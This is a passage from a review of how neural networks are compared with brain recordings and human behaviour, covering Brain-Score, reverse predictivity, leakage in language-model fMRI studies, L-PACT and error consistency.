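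Ahlert and colleagues tried two other ways of averaging. When they rescaled every metric to the same spread, the new ranking correlated at 0.92 with the original. Behavioural scores still dominated, because a few models with extreme neural scores had stretched the neural scale. When they instead averaged each model's ranks across the metrics, the correlation with the original ranking was only 0.47.

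The weights matter more because the metrics correlate only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.198 between pairs of metrics among 80 models with complete results. Oddly, models' scores on one behavioural test, in which people pick the odd one out of three pictures, correlated more strongly with their V1 scores than with their scores on other behavioural tests. Ahlert and colleagues conclude that, if all the metrics are sound, similarity to human perception is best treated as having several dimensions. A high overall Brain-Score in 2024 was mostly evidence that a network's choices resembled people's, and only weak evidence about how well it matched neurons.

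### Better object recognition stopped helping

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and accuracy on its 1,000 categories was the standard measure of progress in computer vision for years. Kubilius and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy and Brain-Score correlated at 0.90 among networks below 70% accuracy, but found no significant correlation above 70%. PNASNet, with 82.9% accuracy, ranked only 13th on Brain-Score.

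They cautioned that the architectures of some of the most accurate networks might have scored better with different training. These networks had used training tricks that barely affect ImageNet accuracy but make a network's features less useful for other tasks, such as predicting neural responses.

Linsley and colleagues later compared models' accuracy with their neural scores on Brain-Score's IT data. The best neural score at each level of accuracy rises until accuracy reaches about 70%, where models explain roughly half of the neural variance, and then falls rather than leveling off.

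Linsley and colleagues found the same reversal with a second set of recordings, first described in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023). Researchers had shown monkeys the same image many times in different positions, so that the recorded neurons responded to one part of it after another. This gave a map of which parts of the image drove the neurons. Linsley's team tested several hundred networks from a public library on these maps. About 30% of the networks matched human accuracy at naming the objects in ImageNet photographs, and four exceeded it. But EVA-02, a 2023 network with superhuman accuracy, predicted the neurons' responses only as well as MobileNetV3, from 2019.

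If scores had only levelled off, the reason might be that the recordings leave little room for improvement. Feather and colleagues report that models already predict standard IT recordings about 90% as well as another monkey's brain does. But a lack of room wouldn't make newer models score worse. Linsley and colleagues suspect that newer networks recognise objects by different features from those primates use, and they have some direct evidence. In an online game called ClickMe, people marked the parts of a photograph that were most useful for recognising the object. The researchers compared these marks with maps of the pixels that most affected each network's decision. A fairly old network trained to resist adversarial images matched people best, capturing about half of the variance in the human maps. More accurate networks matched people less well, and some relied on background textures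 or even on labels visible in the photographs.

When the researchers trained networks to use the features people had marked, the networks also became better at predicting IT. This is better evidence than the trend lines because the researchers changed the features and measured the effect on the neural score. The cause of the original decline is less clear. Among the more accurate networks, differences in size, depth, architecture or training data did not explain which ones predicted the neurons well.

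The decline may also be specific to still images and macaque IT. The V-JEPA 2 models are recent and learn from large amounts of unlabelled video, and they led the ranking by Höfling and colleagues on brain scans of people watching video. So newer models can still score higher on a brain benchmark, though a higher score doesn't show that they work more like a brain.

### What the predictions rest on

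Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, tested whether IT scores reflect object recognition at all. They used Brain-Score's main dataset, in which some images show the same object in the same pose on different backgrounds. They fitted the usual regression on most of the images and kept 168 such pairs for testing. In the control condition, the network received the image the monkey had seen. In the swap condition, it received the same object in the same pose on a different background.

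For the four networks tested, the swap cut the predictions by more than half, so the predictions did not depend only on the object. The remainder may not reflect object recognition either, because the two pictures still shared the object's surface texture, which many networks rely on more than people do.

Feather and colleagues reject the conclusion that predictivity depends too much on backgrounds. IT neurons are known to carry information about more than an object's category, including the background, so a good model of IT should respond to backgrounds too. In their view, the experiment shows that IT does more than recognise objects, but not whether the models resemble it.

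This seems right but incomplete. An IT score is a poor measure of "core object recognition", Brain-Score's term for recognising objects quickly despite changes in view, but it could still be a good measure of similarity to IT. To find out, one could predict one monkey's neural responses from another's and swap the image background for only one of them. If prediction accuracy fell as much as it did for the networks, the networks would be using backgrounds about as much as IT does. A much smaller fall would support Malhotra and Bowers.

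Their more general argument is that a network that represents texture can predict neurons that represent shape, because shape and texture are correlated in photographs. If such correlations are strong enough, two systems could match perfectly while encoding entirely different features. In a longer critique in 2023, Bowers and colleagues argued that researchers should test networks against psychological experiments, which vary one factor at a time to isolate its effect. By their account, networks that do well on benchmarks tend to do very badly on these experiments.

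The Brain-Score team replied that Bowers and colleagues had criticised the leading models of human vision without offering better ones. It objected to testing models one phenomenon at a time, outside any shared benchmark, and said that it was adding new comparisons with human behaviour to the platform. Both sides can be right about much of this, because a network may be the best available model of vision and still owe its score to the wrong features. An experiment that reveals this is more useful on a public platform, where it can be run on every later model. By 2024 Brain-Score included some experiments of this kind, which tested whether networks make errors on the same images as people and whether they rely on shape or texture when the two conflict.

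Other experiments also suggest caution about what a fitted prediction can show. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) used models to predict visual activity in four people and six macaques who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs. Some were language models given only captions of the photographs. Earlier work had found that such models predict activity in the human visual cortex, and some researchers had inferred that language shapes human vision. But the pattern of results was much the same in macaques, which have no language. Captions evidently contain enough information about what is in a scene to predict part of either species' response to it.

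*Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* examined human brain areas that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places. Some units in neural networks also respond mainly to one category, and the researchers tested whether these units explain how well the networks predict such areas. They fitted one set of predictions without those units and another using only those units, and found that the units were neither necessary nor sufficient for accurate prediction. Linear regression can predict a face area's responses well by combining units that individually don't respond like it.

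### Predicting the model from the brain

Brain-Score uses regression to predict brain recordings from a model's features, so features that the brain lacks don't lower the model's score. Suppose two neurons vary independently, and a model has ten independent units, two of which copy the neurons. The model predicts both neurons perfectly. In the reverse direction, the neurons predict two of the ten units perfectly and the other eight not at all, for an average of 20%.

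Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar at York University in Toronto turned this second calculation into a test. *Reverse Predictivity*, published in Nature Machine Intelligence in March 2026, measures how well recordings from macaque IT predict the responses of a network's units. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), Muzellec and Kar used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object on natural backgrounds, and 300 of the same objects as outlines, drawings and other stylised forms.

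Models that explained about half of the variance in IT often contained units that the neurons could not predict. Between monkeys, predictions worked about equally well in both directions. This control rules out the idea that regression between any two complex visual systems is lopsided, but it may not rule out an effect of sampling. Researchers can read out every unit of a network but only a tiny fraction of a monkey's neurons, whereas two monkeys with similar implants are sampled about equally sparsely. Some units may seem unpredictable because the electrodes missed the neurons that would have predicted them.

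Evidence from behaviour makes it less likely that missing electrodes are the only reason some units are poorly predicted. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), a related conference abstract, reports recordings from 288 IT sites in two macaques that were telling apart pairs of the ten objects. It compares the 10% of a network's units that the regressions explained best with the 10% they explained worst. The best-explained units better predicted which images both people and macaques would get right. The pattern was consistent across four networks, including AlexNet and a vision transformer. Missing electrodes alone would give no obvious reason for the poorly predicted units to be worse at predicting behaviour.

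Dodaro (2026), in *CIAN Seminars*, summarises a talk in which Muzellec reported that larger networks, and networks optimised for a single task, do better in the usual direction but worse on the new test, which runs in reverse. Training on several behaviourally meaningful tasks reduced the problem.

Brain-Score added the test in March 2026. The code submission, *Add ReversePredictivity (muzellec2026) benchmark* (2026), by the user S4b1n3, gives AlexNet a score of 0.10 against a ceiling of 0.88. This ceiling differs from the usual one because the noise is in the predictors, which are the neurons. A network's units give the same response every time, so the ceiling is based on how consistent the neurons' responses are.

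Kostousov and colleagues soon showed that researchers can raise the reverse score without using any brain data. They trained a standard image network with an extra penalty that controlled how quickly the variance of its activity falls off from one dimension to the next. A steeper fall-off concentrates the activity in fewer dimensions. In the networks with the steepest fall-off, the neurons explained 29% of the variance in the model's units, up from 12%. To combine the two directions, the researchers used a harmonic mean, which Muzellec and Kar had proposed:

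$$\mathrm{BPI} = \frac{2\,R_{\text{fwd}}\,R_{\text{rev}}}{R_{\text{fwd}} + R_{\text{rev}}}$$

Here R_fwd is the share of neural variance that the model explains, and R_rev is the share of the model's variance that the neurons explain. The combined score, which is the harmonic mean of the two, rose from about 20% to 31%. With R_rev at 29%, a combined score of 31% requires an R_fwd of about 33%, while the starting values imply that R_fwd was originally close to half or more. That loss seems larger than the modest one Kostousov and colleagues describe. A harmonic mean depends mostly on the smaller number, so the combined score can rise while the model gets considerably worse at predicting the brain.

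The experiment also shows a weakness of the reverse score. A network with fewer dimensions is easier to predict from a limited set of neurons, whatever those dimensions represent. The score rightly penalises features that the brain lacks, but it can also reward a network simply for having fewer features.

### Brains as the standard for models

Reverse predictivity still leaves open how high a score should be before a model counts as brain-like. Feather and colleagues propose an answer that they call the NeuroAI Turing Test: a model should be as similar to a brain as one brain is to another. They write M for whatever distance the researcher has chosen, Xᵢ for the responses of animal i and X_m for those of the model, and compare two sets of distances:

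$$\Delta_{\text{organism}} = \{M(X_i, X_j) : i \neq j\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{M(X_m, X_i)\}$$

The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets of distances, and if the distances from model to brain are not systematically larger than those between brains. Feather and colleagues also require a model of a whole animal to pass the same test on behaviour. A network that far exceeds human ability would then fail, because its answers would be distinguishable from a human's.

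The distance M determines how strict the test is. A one-to-one match between units and neurons would be too strict, since even two monkeys' brains don't match neuron for neuron. A flexible regression may be too lenient. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) looks for the narrowest kind of mapping that still predicts one animal's neurons well from another's, then uses only that kind to compare models with brains.

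A pass would also mean much more with ten animals than with two. Two macaques provide only one pair of brains to compare, and a test with so little data can easily miss a difference.

Results so far vary by brain area. Models come about as close to the standard in mouse visual cortex as they do in macaque IT. Even the best models fall far short in the dorsomedial frontal cortex of monkeys, which Feather and colleagues use as a case of predicting what will happen next in a scene. Models also fall short on brain scans of people listening to sounds when researchers compare the distances between stimuli instead of fitting a regression.

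### Similarity patterns across brain regions

Once several models pass, the test can't show which is best. Höfling and colleagues had this problem with their 47 models, because networks as different as V-JEPA 2 and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, scored about equally well. They counted a model as tied with the leader if its average score fell within the leader's margin of error, which they estimated by repeatedly drawing ten people at random from their ten participants, with repeats allowed. Some of the ties may be due to the small number of participants, since a larger group would narrow the margin.

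To separate the tied models, Höfling and colleagues measured how similar each one was to the other brain regions, a method they call alignment pattern analysis. A region such as V1 resembles its neighbours closely and distant regions less, and this pattern should be much the same in everyone. The researchers measured V1's pattern by scoring the similarity between one person's V1 activity and the activity in every visual region of another person. They then made the same list of scores for the model layer that best matched V1, and correlated the two lists.

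Suppose, for example, that the brain's V1 has similarities of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3 to V1, V4 and a face area. On the same regions, one model scores 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and another scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. The models tie on V1, but the first model's pattern of scores correlates almost perfectly with the brain's, while the second's correlates at about −0.1. The second model contains information that is useful for predicting all three regions, but its scores give no evidence that it is a model of V1 in particular.

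The patterns were very consistent from person to person and distinct for each region. The researchers also compared them with the density of nerve fibres between regions, averaged over scans of 1,065 other people. The two agreed better than chance in six regions: the early areas V1, V2 and V3, and three regions of the dorsal stream, a second pathway through the visual cortex. This suggests that the patterns reflect real organisation in the brain, at least in those areas.

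No model reached the level of agreement between people. Models that tied on the usual score often had quite different patterns, and the best model by one criterion was often not the best by the other. The V-JEPA 2 models, which led the usual ranking, did badly on patterns in most regions. When Höfling and colleagues required a model to tie for first place on both criteria, few models qualified in most regions, and V-JEPA 2 usually did not.

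These results come mainly from representational similarity analysis, because regression scores were already at the level of brain-to-brain similarity almost everywhere. They also rest on fairly low scores, and Höfling and colleagues point out that a model can match a brain poorly in many more ways than it can match one closely. Their test is good at eliminating models, but a model that passed it would still have been tested only on activity that researchers observed without intervening.

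Some researchers have begun to test models by intervention. They use a network to design an image that should make a particular neuron fire at a chosen rate, then show the image to a monkey and record the neuron's response. A network is likely to fail this test if it relies on a feature that merely accompanies the right one in photographs, because the designed image can contain one without the other. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, report that a model that predicts neural responses well may not be able to control them. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) similarly reports that, in recordings from monkeys, leading models that had seemed equally good at predicting neurons' firing differed when researchers used them to control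 it.

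## Brain recordings as the reference for language models

Language researchers can't use macaques as a reference, so they record the brains of people reading or listening. Most studies use functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels and typically produces an image every two seconds. Others use electrodes on the surface of the brain (ECoG) or magnetic sensors outside the head (MEG), which track activity on a scale of milliseconds.

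### How a language model gets a brain score

Much of the debate concerns one fMRI dataset that Francisco Pereira and colleagues published in 2018. In its larger experiment, nine people read 96 passages of four sentences each. Each sentence stayed on the screen for four seconds, and the scanner took one image after it.

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) describes how to score a model on these scans. The model processes the same passage, and each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or a piece of a word). Researchers add up the lists for the tokens in each sentence and use ridge regression to predict each voxel's response from the total. As with vision models, the model's score is its best layer's result on held-out inputs.

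In a continuous story, the scans aren't taken at the same times as the words, and blood flow peaks several seconds after the brain activity that causes it. Researchers therefore either spread each word's features over time with a standard curve or include several delayed copies of the features in the regression and fit their weights.

This slow signal and the continuous text make confounds worse than in vision studies. A researcher can show photographs in any order and repeat each one dozens of times, so slow drifts in the recording average out, but the sentences of a passage only make sense in order. Neighbouring sentences share a topic, and the blood response to one may not have faded when the next appears, so neighbouring scans look alike regardless of what the brain is computing. The signal can also rise over the first part of a story, and a model that encodes position in the text can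 predict that rise without representing the content.

### Early scores and leaky test sets

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues scored 43 models on the Pereira data and on two smaller datasets: ECoG from five people reading isolated sentences, and fMRI from five people listening to stories. GPT2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, did best. On one dataset it explained 100% of the variance that was not due to noise. Schrimpf's group took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT-2, may be optimised to predict the next word. Untrained networks with random weights also scored well, which led to speculation that the transformer architecture itself makes computation more brain-like.

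Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed all three datasets and found that earlier studies had assigned individual sentences to training and test sets at random. A test sentence therefore usually had neighbours from its own passage in the training set. Since neighbouring scans look alike, a regression could do well just by identifying the passage.

The researchers built a set of features with no linguistic content. Each sentence has its own column containing a 1, and a blur spreads part of that value to nearby sentences in the same passage, so the features encode only which sentences are close together in time. With randomly chosen test sentences, these features predicted the Pereira scans better than GPT2-XL did. They accounted for 82% of the variance GPT2-XL explained in the larger experiment and 63% in the smaller one. On the story recordings, their R² was about 100 times GPT2-XL's.

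Holding out whole passages removes the leak. It also made the middle layers look most brain-like, instead of the early and late layers that had scored best with random test sentences. In the larger experiment, the layer scores from the two methods correlated at −0.93. On the story recordings, GPT2-XL no longer did better than chance once whole passages were held out.

### Sentence length, position and word meaning

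Feghhi and colleagues then measured how much of a language model's remaining score simpler features could explain. They compared a regression on the simple features alone with one that also included the language model:

$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{simple + model}} - R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{model}}}$$

Suppose the language model alone explains 4% of the variance in the brain recordings, the simple features alone explain 5%, and both together explain 5.5%. The model adds 0.5 percentage points to what the simple features explain, so the simple features account for 87.5% of the model's score (1 − 0.5/4).

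For the untrained GPT2-XL, the number of words in the sentence and the sentence's position in the passage accounted for 98% of the score in one experiment and 100% in the other. The network encodes sentence length even without training because one of its operations turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average. Each token adds a small positive amount to the sentence's total, so longer sentences get larger totals. The network encodes position because it adds a fixed vector for each position in the text, and even a random vector marks a position if it is the same every time. The high scores of untrained networks are therefore poor evidence that the transformer architecture is brain-like.

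Accounting for the trained GPT2-XL's score took more features. The next was a static word embedding, a list of numbers for each word that doesn't depend on context, so "mouse" has the same list whether it means a rodent or a computer device. Further features distinguished word senses and described sentence structure. The table shows the share of the trained model's score that the features account for as each is added.

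| Features | Larger experiment | Smaller experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus static word embeddings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Most of the score therefore requires little or no processing of words in context. An earlier study of the same scans, *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (2024), reached a similar conclusion by altering the sentences given to the model. Changing the content words mattered more than changing word order or function words. The study's main analysis used the leaky test sets, but it noted that the fitted predictions did not easily generalise to new topics.

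The formula for Ω is somewhat unfavorable to language models, because it attributes all the predictive power they share with the simple features to the simple features. That is fair for a nuisance such as scanner drift, but less clearly so for a word's position in its sentence, which accounted for 82% of the trained GPT2-XL's score in the ECoG data. Brain activity at those electrodes changes over the course of a sentence, probably as the reader builds up its meaning. If so, a regression that removes the effect of position also removes some of the signal from the language processing the researchers wanted to study.

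A follow-up by Hadidi, Feghhi and Song in Nature Communications, first released as the preprint *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, covered more models, methods and datasets. Position and word rate predicted brain activity competitively with trained models and again fully accounted for the untrained models' scores. How researchers extracted a model's activity could also favour one class of model over another. Hadidi and colleagues note that many studies avoid these mistakes, and a public review of the preprint in *Open reviews* (2025) likewise limits the problem of shuffled test sets to "a particular thread of papers". The early near-perfect scores were largely wrong, but many later studies hold out whole stories or runs for testing and still predict brain activity above chance.

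### L-PACT and its controls

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) introduces L-PACT, which puts each comparison between a model and a brain recording through four demanding tests to assess how much it can establish beyond prediction.

In the prediction test, the model's features must predict held-out recordings better than both simple stimulus properties and the best of several control targets and features, including random features, shuffled text and features shifted in time. The relational test checks whether the model's similarities to different brain sites follow the same pattern as the brain's own, much like the alignment pattern analysis used for vision models. In the mechanism test, Jia removes one quantity, such as surprisal (how unexpected each word is), from the model's features and checks whether prediction worsens most for the matching brain signals. The reliability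 test compares the model's score with the agreement between brain recordings.

Jia applied L-PACT to six small models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, using two datasets recorded with electrodes and one with MEG. None of the 146 final comparisons passed any of the tests, and Jia classified all of them as explained by controls.

Jia included positive controls, cases that ought to pass, because a test that nothing passes may be broken. A simulated signal planted in the data passed all four tests. The recordings were repeatable, and most of the checks for responses to word onsets and loudness gave the expected result. In the most informative control, a brain recording replaced the model. For one electrode dataset, recordings from one session passed the relational test against another session in 744 of 864 comparisons. For the other, one listener's recordings did not pass overall when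 they were used in place of another's.

These controls are useful but incomplete. The control with a brain in the model's place covers only the relational and reliability tests, so only the simulation shows that it is possible to pass all four. The brain control also uses the electrode datasets, whereas 134 of the 146 comparisons come from the MEG dataset. A real listener failed in one dataset, so a model's failure there is hard to interpret.

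The prediction results are also surprisingly weak. Only 35 of 414 comparisons had a positive correlation with the held-out recordings before any controls, so in most cases there was hardly any predictive success for the controls to explain. Jia's other 2026 study, described earlier, found widespread positive predictions, some of which beat the controls. The failures on the mechanism test add little information because L-PACT required a comparison to pass the prediction test first.

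L-PACT also requires a model to pass every test to count as aligned, so an excellent result on one can't make up for a narrow failure on another. If a truly brain-like model had an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it would pass all four only 41% of the time. Jia accepts this loss of sensitivity in exchange for strictness, and acknowledges that the controls may also remove some of the signal from genuine language processing. A pass would therefore be impressive. The failures show that these data provide no strong evidence of brain-like computation in these small models, but they don't show that the models compute differently from brains.

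### One story in three languages

A larger fMRI study used a more ordinary regression and found clearer signs of prediction. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. The researchers divided the audiobook, which lasts a little over an hour and a half, into nine sections and held out one whole section at a time for testing. Their main model was multilingual BERT, a 12-layer network trained to fill in missing words.

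The model predicted activity across a wide set of brain regions, and these regions overlapped substantially between the three languages. The correlations were small but consistent, at most about 0.04 when averaged over a large brain network. De Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues (2026) found something similar with 21 languages in *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain*. Regressions fitted on speakers of some languages could predict the responses of speakers of others without further fitting.

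Yang and colleagues then tested the popular explanations of the scores. If a model processes language in the same stages as the brain, its early layers should best match sensory regions and its later layers should best match regions that handle later stages. They found no such progression that held across languages. BERT's activity changed a good deal from layer to layer, but its brain scores stayed mostly the same.

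Two other proposed explanations for the match, that it comes from predicting words or from compressing information into fewer dimensions, did no better. Neither surprisal nor the number of effective dimensions, measured at every layer, followed the rise and fall of the brain scores.

FastText, which gives each word a static embedding, predicted brain recordings as well as BERT or better in all three languages. But the two models differ in training data and in many other ways, so Yang and colleagues also compared BERT's last layer with its own input, which contains no context. The last layer explained additional variance in 46 of 416 brain regions, and the input explained none that the last layer missed. Context evidently improves prediction, but too little to give BERT an overall advantage over good static embeddings.

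The study may underestimate the effect of context, because BERT received only the current sentence, about 15 words on average. The story also has simple grammar and a mostly linear plot, so listeners may seldom need a long context to understand a word. Even so, a robust score in three languages was weak evidence of which computation produced it. Much of the score could come from word meanings, which both the model and the brain must represent somehow.

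### Who did what to whom

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" use the same words, so word meanings alone can't distinguish them. Dolan (2026) uses this example in *Human brains track who did what to whom* to introduce a study of sentence structure. In natural stories, sentences with different structures nearly always have different words too. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) wrote 108 sentences to separate structure from word choice in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*.

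The sentences formed six families, one of which began with "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants added words or replaced one, while others swapped the roles, as in "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Thirty people read every sentence four times in a high-resolution scanner. The researchers used RSA to compare the brain responses with several kinds of model.

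Across all 5,778 sentence pairs, transformers matched the brain's language regions no better than a simple average of static word embeddings did. This is unsurprising, since most of the sentences are about different things. The informative comparison is between sentences from the same family, which form 918 of the pairs and share many words.

| Model of sentence meaning | Correlation with the brain within families |
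|---|---|
| Average of static word embeddings | −0.204 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 |
| Graph of the sentence's structure | 0.047 |
| Separate embedding for each role | 0.070 |

The first correlation is negative because averaging gives role-swapped sentences nearly identical representations, while brain responses to them are relatively different. Transformers do much better than averaging, but they still place swapped sentences too close together. The two models that explicitly represent who did what to whom match the brain recordings best, though their correlations are small.

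This result is more specific than a low overall brain score because it identifies what the transformers' representations get wrong. But it concerns how those representations are arranged, and they may still contain the information about roles. RSA uses the distances between representations without reweighting them, whereas a regression could give more weight to directions that encode roles. The best model in the table uses GPT-4, itself a transformer, to label each word's role, so a transformer can work out who did what even if that information isn't prominent in a single vector for the whole sentence.

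Other people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning, and their ratings had almost zero correlation with the brain data within families. This result is unexplained, but it may mean that the brain distances reflect something other than the similarity of meaning that people perceive. eLife assessed an earlier version, *When word order matters* (2025), and called the evidence "solid" while noting that the stimuli were highly controlled.

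### Layers and the timing of brain responses

The best evidence for a deeper resemblance comes from faster recordings. In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) used MEG from three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. For each moment around the start of a word, they fitted a regression to predict the activity of a model's layers from the MEG sensors. They then recorded when each layer's score peaked.

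Deeper layers peaked later, and averaged over nine models, the correlation between a layer's depth and its peak time was 0.99. Untrained networks showed no such order, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. Among eight models that differed only in size, the correlation rose from a non-significant 0.44 for the smallest to 0.96 for the largest. For one model with three billion parameters, it rose from 0.19 without context to 0.93 with 1,000 words of context.

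Another group had seen the same order in people listening to a 30-minute podcast, according to HealthDay's *Study finds human language processing mirrors how AI understands words*. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that correlations between models and fMRI hold with fewer dimensions and under new similarity measures, but only for models trained on human language. That makes a purely statistical artefact less likely, though models also learn word meanings from training on human language.

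Differences between the studies may explain why the timing results seem to contradict those of Yang and colleagues. An fMRI signal unfolds over seconds, so it can hide an order that unfolds within one second. Yang and colleagues also relied mainly on BERT, which uses the words on both sides of a gap, and Raugel and colleagues found a much weaker order in models of that kind. BERT also had only a sentence of context, and the order in time depends heavily on context.

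The correlation of 0.99 describes only the order and spacing of nine peaks, and the match between model and brain at each peak can still be modest. The order may also have a simpler explanation. The deeper layers of a model that predicts the next word tend to contain information about that word, which the listener hears a few hundred milliseconds later. Deep layers could then match later brain activity partly because that activity is a response to the next word. This would fit the weaker order in BERT, which doesn't learn by predicting the next word. Raugel and colleagues found the order for both expected and surprising words, but they sorted words by how predictable each word itself was, so this check doesn't settle what the deep layers contain about the following word.

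### Making a model less brain-like

All of this evidence comes from models as their developers trained them. Another approach is to change a model's similarity to the brain and see what else changes. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained models to predict brain recordings badly.

Merlin and Toneva started with BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, and used fMRI recordings from people who had read a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from a radio programme. They attached a small component to each model and trained it to predict the recordings from the model's activity. Ordinarily, training would also adjust the model to make this prediction easier. They reversed the sign of that adjustment, so the model changed to make prediction harder while the component learned to predict the recordings. The model also continued to train on its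 usual language task, to preserve its general ability.

The control models had the same training, except that the scans were shuffled and no longer matched the text. Merlin and Toneva kept only pairs in which the first model predicted brain recordings significantly worse than its control but did about equally well at the language task. They then trained simple classifiers on the models' activity for more than 200 datasets, which covered grammar, word meaning, reasoning and other aspects of language.

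Overall, the less brain-like models did worse than their controls. The effect was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance on one set of scans (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent on the other, where the training had also removed less of the similarity. The main score counts how often one model significantly beats the other, so it measures how widespread the damage was better than how large it was.

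Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain similarity is important for linguistic competence, but their result can be read more modestly. Feghhi and colleagues showed that word meaning, along with sentence length and position, makes up a large part of what predicts the brain. A model that must stop predicting the brain has to lose some of this information, which classifiers for meaning and grammar need. The control used shuffled scans, which offer no consistent information to remove, so it can't show whether the damage comes from losing something specific to brains or from losing ordinary facts about the text. A control that removed static word embeddings instead would help to distinguish these explanations.

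### Making a model more brain-like

In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) instead trained three Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, to match brain recordings. Using the 627 sentences of the Pereira data, Rahbar trained each model both to predict the next token and to increase the CKA between one of its layers and the fMRI responses, which were averaged across people and reduced to 128 dimensions. For the smallest model, CKA rose from 0.10 to 0.34. Rahbar estimated a ceiling of 0.54 from the agreement between two halves of the participants.

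Rahbar also trained models towards control targets, which were either the same fMRI responses assigned to the wrong sentences or random noise with the same number of dimensions. These models reached 0.31 when Rahbar scored them against the real responses. Only 0.03 of the final score depended on matching the right brain response to the right sentence. For the two larger models, the figure was 0.06 to 0.07.

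Ordinary CKA's upward bias is part of the explanation. Rahbar found that two unrelated targets with k dimensions and n sentences score about k/n against each other. For the targets in this study, that is 128/627, or 0.20. Researchers can calculate this baseline before training anything, and debiased CKA would largely remove it.

The training procedure probably made the problem worse. It computed CKA on batches of only 16 sentences, far fewer than the target's 128 dimensions, and CKA's bias is large with so few inputs. A model could raise its score just by making its representations of the sentences about equally different from one another, and this would work just as well with a shuffled or random target.

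The models' grammar did not detectably improve. Rahbar tested them on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which a model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The smallest model scored 74.5% after training on the real brain responses, compared with 74.1% without any brain training and 74.2% with shuffled responses. The data are consistent with a true benefit of up to about 1.4 percentage points. The two larger models showed no significant gain either.

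### Why the two experiments disagree

| | Merlin and Toneva | Rahbar |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Reduce similarity to the brain | Increase similarity to the brain |
| Brain data | Individual people reading long texts | Average over people reading 627 sentences |
| Similarity measure | Regression | Linear CKA |
| Control | Shuffled scans | Shuffled scans or noise |
| Language test | Classifiers on 200+ datasets | Grammatical choices on BLiMP |
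| Result | Worse than the control | No detectable gain |

The two results can both be right. A text model has already learned word meanings and grammar from vast amounts of text. Removing the part of this knowledge that also predicts brain responses would make the model worse, but a few hundred noisy brain responses may add nothing new.

The interventions also differed in strength. Merlin and Toneva kept only pairs of models with a significant drop in brain prediction. Rahbar's training changed the model's geometry greatly, but only a small part of the change was specific to the brain, so the experiment hardly tests what a large increase in true similarity would do. The outcome measures differed too. A classifier can detect changes in a model's internal activity that never affect which of two sentences the model assigns a higher probability, and BLiMP covers only grammar.

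Merlin and Toneva trained some models to predict the brain better, and these beat the control models in every setting. But the controls had received the reversed training on shuffled scans, which may have harmed them. The brain-tuned models beat the original models, which had no brain training, in most settings but lost to them in some. A fairer control for brain-tuning would use shuffled scans without reversing the training signal, as Rahbar's experiment did.

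Adding brain data may help more when it contains information the model lacks. Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, trained two speech models on fMRI from three people who had each listened to about 16 hours of stories. These models had learned from audio alone, so they probably captured less about meaning than a text model does. Brain-tuning raised their similarity to the brain by up to 50%, including for people whose scans were not used in training, and improved their performance on tasks that depend on meaning. Moussa and Toneva also trained speech models on the internal activity of a language model instead of brain recordings, which can show whether the benefit requires brain data or just a good source of information about meaning.

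## Human errors and perceptual choices as the reference

Recording people's choices is much cheaper than recording their brains, and researchers can compare the choices with a model's without matching neurons to units. They still have to correct raw agreement for chance, because two accurate classifiers will agree on most pictures anyway.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency for this purpose. It begins by marking each answer as right or wrong. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of items that both classifiers get right or both get wrong. The next step is to work out how often they would agree if their errors were independent. If the person's accuracy is p and the model's is m, this is

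$$c_{\text{exp}} = pm + (1-p)(1-m)$$

where the first term covers items that both get right and the second covers items that both get wrong. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between raters, then expresses the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A kappa of 1 means that the two make errors on exactly the same items, and 0 means that their errors overlap as much as chance predicts. For the ten-item test from the opening section, where the reference is right on items 1 to 8, the scores are:

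| Model | Items right | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 8 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1 |
| B | 3 to 10 | 0.60 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| C | 1 to 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

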